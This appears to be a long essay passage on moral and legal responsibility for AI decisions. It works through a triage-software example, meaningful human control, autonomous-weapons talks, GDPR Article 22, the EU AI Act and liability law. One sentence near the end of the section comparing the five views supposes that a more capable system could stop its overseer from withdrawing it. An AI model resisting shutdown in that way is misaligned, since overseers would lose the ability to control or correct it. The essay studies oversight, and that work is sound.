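Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that letting a machine decide can wrong a person even when the decision is correct. She focuses on high-stakes decisions by people such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person affected. She thinks someone who receives a life sentence, or learns that nobody will pay for a treatment they need to survive, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for their life.

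The argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. To show this respect, someone has to make the decision her own and appreciate how serious it is. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks AI can't do it, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability.

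She adds that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, and writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case". Doctors rely on statistics about other patients too, so that can't be the whole problem. But a doctor can also ask whether this patient differs from the others in some way that matters.

Susienka's argument conflicts with the claim that a machine's inner states are irrelevant. Dignum would want a human to answer even if the machine had a rich inner life, whereas Susienka wants a human to decide largely because the machine has none. She also argues that even if AI could bear the moral weight, it wouldn't have the obligations that people have to one another, and we would still have to ask whether to hand those over. A critic could reply that a doctor acquires duties to her patients by taking the job, and that a conscious machine might acquire them in the same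 way.

Another of her reasons concerns the people who stop deciding. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular defendant keeps facing the question of whether the law is right. Judges who only reported a machine's sentences might stop asking. This reason doesn't depend on what machines are like, so it would still apply if a machine turned out to be conscious.

The hardest question for Susienka is how much accuracy to give up for a human decision. She argues that something is lost when a machine decides, even if it reaches the same conclusion as human experts, but this doesn't show what to do if the machine is more accurate. An innocent defendant would probably prefer an accurate machine to a judge who felt the seriousness of the sentence but wrongly convicted them. Susienka leaves it to public debate which cases should carry a right to a human decision.

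The triage desk may not be one of them. The nurse has a duty of care and a wrong ranking can lead to a death, but Susienka focuses on decisions that are less urgent than those made by weapons and self-driving cars. A patient with chest pain may care more about a fast, accurate ranking than about who made it. If the patient is entitled to a human decision, though, the nurse's click doesn't provide one, because by Susienka's standard someone who passes on a machine's conclusion without endorsing it as her own hasn't borne its weight.

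### If a machine were conscious

If scientists found a reliable test for consciousness and the triage software passed it, Dignum and Bryson could no longer appeal to doubt about whether the software was conscious. They could still insist that the board and the vendor answer to the family, since the software would still have no money and no authority over the hospital. If the software could also suffer, Bryson would need a new argument that no penalty could matter to it, and both would have to accept that people need a good reason to delete it.

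If the software could suffer, Sparrow and Véliz would lose their main reason for ruling out blame. But sentience is not enough for moral agency, so before blaming it they would still have to ask whether the software understood what a low ranking meant for a patient, and whether that understanding could have led it to choose differently.

If the software were conscious, List, like Floridi and Sanders, would not have to change his view of responsibility, because none of them makes consciousness a condition for it. But List could no longer decide the software's status only by what was useful to others, because it might now have rights of its own. Susienka would have to say whether a conscious machine could bear the moral weight without sharing human vulnerability. If it could, her case for having humans decide would depend on the duties people owe one another and what they lose when they stop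 deciding.

Anyone who then wanted to blame the software would also have to consider what might excuse it. It didn't choose the records it learned from, and it may have had no way to examine the patient or refuse the job. If having only forty seconds per patient helps excuse the nurse, these facts should help excuse the software.

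## The view that responsibility needs meaningful human control

Many philosophers and campaigners hold that naming a person as responsible for a machine's decisions is fair only if that person has real control over what the machine does, which they call meaningful human control. A hospital policy that names the nurse as responsible, for example, does not give her more time to judge a ranking or more power to change it. Supporters of this view agree with Matthias that blame requires control, but they think people can keep control of a machine that acts by itself if engineers and institutions design for it.

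### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to talks at the United Nations. The group's principle is that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and "thus morally responsible" for them. If responsibility follows from control, as "thus" implies, an army can't make an officer responsible just by naming one.

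The principle became popular before anyone had worked out what would satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply a theory. They first explain why a human presence isn't enough. An operator may do no more than press a button by reflex when a light goes on. She may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter most morally, or she may not know what the system can really do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and capacity, so a charge against such an operator could be hard to prove as well as unfair.

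Their theory adapts what the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise a reason to go outside, such as a person in the street who needs help, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult to act on that reason, which excuses him. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but they are somebody else's reasons.

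Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. In their view, people can remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine. They turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the machine and the organisation around it.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the reasons that the relevant people have for and against what it does, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a system that tracks people's reasons would have behaved differently if those reasons, or the relevant facts, had been different.

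Good results don't prove that a system does this. In one well-known example, an image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The triage software could have a similar fault if it learned from old records that patients who came by ambulance were usually the sickest. It would rank most patients sensibly. But the patient who died came by taxi, and the software would have given the same patient a high priority if they had come by ambulance. Clinicians want the queue to depend on how dangerous it is for each patient to wait, but the software would be responding to how the patient arrived.

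Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system based on probabilities can meet the condition if it is reliable enough for its purpose. The relevant reasons may also be those of someone other than the operator. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities have set, even if its owner interprets them differently.

Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may remain under control if it has a separate lane. Similarly, the hospital could send everyone with breathing difficulties straight to a doctor, so that the software never has to rank them.

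A system can be under control and still do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, which are bad, and she is clearly to blame for what it does.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her, or demand an explanation, because of those effects and her own role.

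The name comes from the way philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as when the driver with epilepsy decided to get in her car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with several people and a machine. In an emergency, pilots normally defer to the systems that steer airliners away from a collision. A pilot should check before the flight that the system will let him do his duty. If he skips the check and then can't avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. If the designers made a proper check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them instead.

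The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it safely. The commanders agree, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this is a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well and each relevant fact was known to someone.

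Kiener would probably say that the programmers and commanders all owe the victims an answer. But the tracing condition is also meant to prevent harm. Someone who knows that a weapon is unreliable and that she will have to answer for it has the information and the motive to keep it out of use.

### Two versions of the triage desk

In one version of the triage case, the nurse approves every ranking and the software still isn't under meaningful human control. It gives too much weight to arrival by ambulance, so it fails the tracking condition. The vendor's engineers know it is unreliable for patients who arrive by other means, but they expect nurses to catch the errors. The nurse knows she will have to answer for the rankings, but her training was a sales demonstration, and her screen doesn't show what produced each score. The board has looked only at average waiting times. Nobody both understands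 the software's weakness and expects to answer for it, so the tracing condition fails too.

In another version, most rankings take effect without anyone's approval, but the software is under control. Before the hospital uses it, clinicians list the dangers that should move a patient up the queue. The vendor tests the software on old records, changing one detail at a time, such as how the patient arrived, and corrects it until only medically relevant details affect the ranking. The software hands any patient unlike those in the tests to a nurse, who has time for a proper examination because she no longer has to approve all the other rankings. A senior emergency doctor has studied the software's remaining errors. She can change the thresholds or withdraw the software the same night, and she knows that families will bring their complaints to her.

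A patient could still die because of a wrong ranking in this second version. The doctor would then owe the family an explanation, and it would be fair to ask whether she was at fault. She might not be, if a careful person would have accepted the small risk of such an error.

### A gap in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think that every harm from a machine is either blameless or indirectly somebody's fault. They believe that searching for somebody to blame distracts from the real problem, which is how much control there is over the machine. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, adopts their idea of a blameless harm and gives three conditions for it: nobody intended the harm, nobody was negligent or reckless, and it resulted from an accident entirely beyond anyone's control. The harm caused by Williams's careful lorry driver would meet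 all three.

On this view, deserved blame is never missing, although control can be. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp say that a machine has a control gap if it controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk at a morally acceptable level.

In the hospital example, either kind of gap can occur without the other. If the vendor admits that it skipped its tests, the family knows whom to blame, but the software remains dangerous until someone repairs it. In the version with the senior doctor, the software may be as safe as anyone could reasonably demand, yet a patient may still die from an error that is nobody's fault.

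Matthias would call that death a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp agree with him that nobody is to blame for it, but disagree with him about whether it still calls for blame. Their argument does give the hospital a sensible reason to reduce the risk to patients first, without waiting for philosophers to settle that disagreement.

It does less to meet the family's other demands. Khomkhunsorn agrees that there is no gap in culpability but argues that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. People who rely heavily on automation can come to feel that its results aren't their own, and then they don't explain them or try to improve them. Khomkhunsorn wants to use the tracing condition to restore their sense of responsibility. If that is right, the hospital would still need to restore its staff's sense of responsibility even after making the software safer.

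### Whose reasons count, and how anyone could tell

Critics say that meaningful human control is too vague to guide engineers or lawmakers. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Even the more precise tracking condition gives different answers depending on whose reasons are relevant. The hospital board may care most about average waits, while emergency doctors worry about rare, deadly mistakes. Software that shortens the average wait by neglecting unusual patients tracks the board's reasons but not the doctors'.

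Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people with different moral views may disagree about whether a system meets the condition. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds that existing accounts use "reasons" ambiguously. The word can mean the considerations that actually move people or the ones that ought to move them. If it means the first, a hospital could meet the condition with software that faithfully carries out a bad policy. If it means the second, somebody has to decide what a good policy is before anyone can test the software. This makes the concept harder to use, but it is still useful. Courts also need moral judgement to decide what counts as negligence, and some cases, such as the operator who presses a button by reflex, are clear on any reading.

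Testing is a harder problem. Tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that haven't happened, and no tester can try them all. The vendor can confirm that how a patient arrives no longer affects the ranking and still miss another irrelevant detail that does. Tracing depends on what a person understands, which is hard to judge from paperwork. A certificate proves that the senior doctor attended a course, but asking her to predict how the software will rank unfamiliar cases would be more informative.

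The demands on that person can also be very high. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. An official procedure can require a general to consider all this even if she isn't able to.

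Another objection is that a system can meet both conditions with no human close to the decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, think that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep control without this if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets, because they will then use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that today's procedures are enough for future weapons. They also think that the kind of weapon available in 2018, when they wrote, would not be under meaningful human control if it started attacks by itself on a chaotic battlefield.

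At the hospital, this means that a doctor asleep at home could be in control of tonight's rankings. Doctors already use standing instructions to control much of what nurses do. But an instruction covers only what its author foresaw, while a nurse in the waiting room might notice that a patient has turned grey. Susienka would add that a patient may deserve a decision from someone who has considered that patient's own case. The two conditions allow a hospital to provide such a person but don't require it to.

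### What states have agreed about weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) uses a different phrase, requiring autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where and for how long to use a weapon, so the phrase doesn't imply that a person must approve each target. Sari (2026) reports in *Target Selection by AWS* that armed forces have so far used autonomous targeting mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, but expects this to change as the technology improves.

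Most of the international negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked for three years on the elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the group's description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers meant it for.

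The group's earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that the chair had asked delegates whether this allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. Asaro and Roorda disagree on this question.

By the end of the talks, the wording was "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to put "human" before both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but accepted the change because it understood the text to mean that humans exercise the control. Turkey said for the record that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control. At a meeting a week later, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own methods (United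 Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, unofficial transcript). A government could accept the phrase on those terms without changing how it uses any weapon.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on further late changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

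These deletions affect the tracing condition, because a commander can hardly understand the possible effects of a weapon she can't predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross had made a similar point in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which calls testing and predictability essential to meaningful human control. The chair said the final text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its likely effects. If so, the states kept the general aim but dropped some of the specific ways to check whether it is met.

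The Red Cross also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. Like the separate lane for self-driving cars, this rule would keep machines out of situations they can't judge.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Any member can block a decision, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On 21 November the members agreed to spend two more years developing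 an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding. A month before the meeting, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations.

Until then, the general law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol devoted to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on states and individuals. A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit may well breach them by using it. The law therefore already requires some control, though it doesn't specify how much human involvement each attack needs.

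The expert group's draft also stated that responsibility and accountability can't pass to machines. The campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed that sentence in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. A government that accepted the draft's sentence but rejected the campaign's addition would hold a commander accountable for everything a weapon did, even if she had no realistic way to foresee or prevent it.

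### Where the five views part

The five views disagree about whether the inner states of a machine at the triage desk matter. Dignum would hold people responsible whatever the software is like, and Matthias's argument doesn't depend on any claim about the machine's mind. Véliz thinks that only a being that can feel could be to blame, while List's conditions for responsibility don't mention consciousness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven always trace a machine's behaviour back to a human being, but the theory they borrow from Fischer and Ravizza doesn't mention consciousness either. A machine that responded to moral reasons, and understood that others might blame it for its decisions, would come close to meeting that theory's conditions.

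A second question is whether the law can assign responsibility without settling the first. It probably can for compensation, which doesn't depend on blame. Punishment is more difficult, because a person who lacked control can object that her conviction is unjust, and the machine's lack of a mind doesn't refute that objection.

Whether human reviewers catch errors also matters. If nurses notice most wrong rankings even with only forty seconds for each, a rule that requires their approval protects patients and weakens the complaint that they lack real control. If they approve nearly everything, the rule mainly ensures that someone can be blamed for an accident. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a triage desk and a courtroom.

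Danaher expects people to look for scapegoats, and Kiener warns against arbitrarily picking a few people from the many who owe an answer. Experiments, including one on tracking and tracing, can measure whom people blame, but whether those people deserve it depends partly on which view of control is correct.

Finally, the views require someone who can stop the system, though for different reasons. Dignum and Bryson want the people who answer for a machine to be able to prevent further harm. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the people behind a system must be able to act before the harm occurs. Matthias's responsibility gap grows as people lose the ability to intervene. The senior doctor can withdraw the triage software with a phone call. If a more capable system could prevent that, she might understand exactly what it was doing and accept that it was her job to answer for it, but have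 no control over it.

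## What the law requires of reviewers, companies and machines

A judge can decide who must explain the patient's death, or pay for it, without deciding whether the triage software has a mind. Legislators usually place duties on the people and companies that built, sold or used a system, because a court can question and fine them. The American statutes against AI personhood confirm this arrangement and add little to it. Most of the legal difficulty concerns people: a hospital may appoint a reviewer who has no time to review, or a victim may have a right to an explanation that the company doesn't have.

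### When a machine decides alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

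This right applies even if nobody invokes it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, with three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which triage software can hardly work without. The hospital would need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

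A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve" and then claiming that a human had decided. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The triage nurse probably fails that test, because she sees only a ranking and can't change it without a doctor's signature. The hospital would then have to treat the ranking as an automated decision under the guidelines, even though it has to pass through her.

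Under this rule, if the hospital gave the nurse enough time and real authority, its decisions would no longer be solely automated, and patients would lose the protections of Article 22. That makes sense if those protections exist to secure the nurse's judgement. But if she still trusts a bad score and ranks a patient wrongly, that patient has to look for a remedy outside Article 22.

### A score can be a decision

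A person who makes the final decision may still depend on a score that software produced. The Court of Justice considered this problem in a dispute over a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

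The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule on automated decisions applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low.

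The judges also considered what would happen if they ruled the other way. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic, because it would not have made a decision. The lender would have made one, but couldn't explain the score because lenders generally don't know how it is calculated. An applicant could then be refused without learning why from either company.

This reasoning makes it harder for companies to evade the law by dividing the work between them, but it leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. The article clearly covers a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bank whose staff overrule the score in one case out of five. The ruling also did not settle OQ's own case. The judges sent it back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits such scoring, as the law firm Michalsons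 explains. The Wiesbaden court had already said it seriously doubted this, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score and not how an agency produces it.

If a court applied the same reasoning to the hospital, it would ask how often nurses depart from the software's ranking. If they almost never do, the ranking plays the determining role, regardless of who is supposed to decide under the hospital's policy.

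### Five abilities

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its wording as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and emergency triage. Providers must supply these systems in a way that gives the people overseeing them five abilities.

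The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the triage vendor knows that its software underrates patients who don't come by ambulance, it must tell the hospital. The display must also make monitoring possible. A nurse who sees one ranking at a time can't notice that the software has ranked breathless elderly patients low all week.

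The reviewer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. This is the least demanding item on the list, because a vendor might try to satisfy it with a warning on the login screen. A reviewer who knows about the bias can still trust the machine she is using too much.

The nurse must also be able to interpret the output correctly. "Low priority" might mean that the patient is unlikely to die tonight, or that the patient can safely wait four hours. A nurse who confuses the two will make mistakes even when the software is right.

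The next ability is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The triage nurse can't usefully do this when no doctor is free to sign. She also needs to be able to reverse a ranking while the patient is still in the waiting room, because reversing it after the patient has died can't help.

Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a machine tool, a safe state may mean only that the blade stops. A triage queue is more complicated, because forty people will still be waiting. The hospital would need a current list of patients and enough staff to rank them by hand, or stopping the system would itself put patients in danger.

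Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a gate and a switch can both comply. But when software identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

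The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so vendors can argue that a particular system needs less. It covers much of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, including that the overseer be in a position to understand the system. But its list omits the condition's requirement that she also understand that others may hold her responsible for the system's effects.

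### What the hospital would have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Without authority, they could not use even a well-designed override. The hospital must also follow the vendor's instructions and monitor the system's performance. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

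If the hospital has reason to think the software may endanger patients even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use of the software and tell the vendor and the public authority that supervises such products. After a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately, then the authority. It must also tell patients that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

The hospital has to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A bereaved family may take longer than six months to suspect that the software played any part. If the logs are gone by then, the family will have lost the best record of what the software received and produced.

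Article 14 concerns the provider's design and Article 26 concerns the deployer's organisation, so none of these duties falls on the nurse personally. A hospital that failed to train her would be in breach, and it couldn't comply merely by writing her name on a form. She may still face disciplinary action or a negligence claim under other laws.

### Rules that have not started yet

As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The triage software could fall into either group, depending on whether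 the law also treats it as a medical device.

According to the preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay occurred because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check them. This made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they weaken a more general duty to educate staff about AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

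Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. According to Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without additional obligations, as long as it doesn't materially change the design. A vendor could therefore have a reason to leave old triage software unchanged, even though an improved version might be safer. Cooley gives a final date of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

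It is less clear whether people already have the Act's right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

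If the patient had died in December 2026, the family couldn't accuse the hospital of breaching Article 14 or Article 26. They would have to rely on the GDPR, medical device rules and ordinary negligence law.

### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, describes what these abilities require in practice in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A regulator or judge could use the document to recognise a sham review, although it does not interpret the law. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit her role.

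Giving people a way to override a machine doesn't guarantee that they control its decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who looked only at the software would have found the override and concluded that the advisers were in control.

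A reviewer can have the power to act but the wrong intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated demands for repayment. Staff were responsible for checking the demands, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded issuing more notices. The EDPS concludes that staff could have overridden the system, but management had given them other priorities. The triage nurse would be in a similar position if the hospital judged her on how quickly she cleared the queue.

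The EDPS adds that organisations must give reviewers enough time, and that the amount depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. By the same reasoning, forty seconds may be enough to check that the triage software has the right patient's record, but not to judge whether its assessment of the patient's condition is right.

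The EDPS advises presuming that a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then supervise the system as if it acted alone. This presumption is stricter than asking whether a human made the final decision, and it fits the Court's approach in the SCHUFA case. It would also shift the burden of proof from the nurse to the hospital, which would have to show that she had a real choice.

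The EDPS places much of the responsibility for meeting the four conditions on employers and providers rather than on the reviewer. It also warns them against using human review to justify software that performs badly. Experiments can test whether review catches errors even when all four conditions hold.

### Who pays for the death

The family's most promising claim for compensation from the vendor would be under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles a long dispute.

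A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The family would have to prove that the software was defective, that the patient suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. They could hardly do this without seeing the vendor's files. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose those files. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions.

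The directive allows a defence that resembles Matthias's argument from unpredictability, though EU countries may restrict it. The vendor can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The vendor's own ignorance isn't enough. This defence would be hard to use for a tendency to underrate patients who arrive by taxi, because a tester could have found it by changing how patients arrived in old records.

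Even under liability without fault, however, the vendor is liable only if the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. Suppose the software made fewer dangerous mistakes than experienced nurses do, but this was one of its mistakes. The vendor could argue that nobody may reasonably expect triage to be perfect, so the software wasn't defective. If the court agreed, the family would get nothing from the vendor. Under the directive, the court doesn't have to decide whether the vendor was careless, but it must still decide how much risk is acceptable, which is nearly as difficult.

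The hospital uses the software but does not normally manufacture it, so a claim against it would depend mainly on national law, which usually requires fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family's chances against a hospital that trained its nurses badly therefore still vary between EU countries.

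### Blaming the software in court

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This prevents companies from using that argument to avoid liability, which would be the legal form of what Chowdhury calls moral outsourcing. A court can apply the law without deciding whether the system is an agent of any kind.

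AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, though. The person suing must still prove her case, and the defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. A vendor in California could not say "the software decided this by itself", but it could say "no careful company would have foreseen this". Matthias thinks the second argument leads to a responsibility gap.

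A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, visited Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. When Moffatt asked for the money, Air Canada refused.

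British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

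The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it shows how the law can deal with an apparent promise that nobody made. The tribunal asked whether the airline had been careful about the information it gave customers, not whether the chatbot understood what it was saying or whether any employee had meant to offer Moffatt a discount. Money could put Moffatt in roughly the position the chatbot had led him to expect, but a patient told by a triage chatbot to expect a doctor within the hour might need a remedy that money can't provide.

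### Other countries

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies may let software make most significant decisions alone. They must tell people about such decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted. The Act also puts into statute the regulators' test that a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A British lender therefore needs less justification for automating refusals than a German one, but it can't avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer.

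South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's approach. It treats loan screening and some medical uses as high-impact. The companies responsible must arrange human supervision and be able to explain results. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

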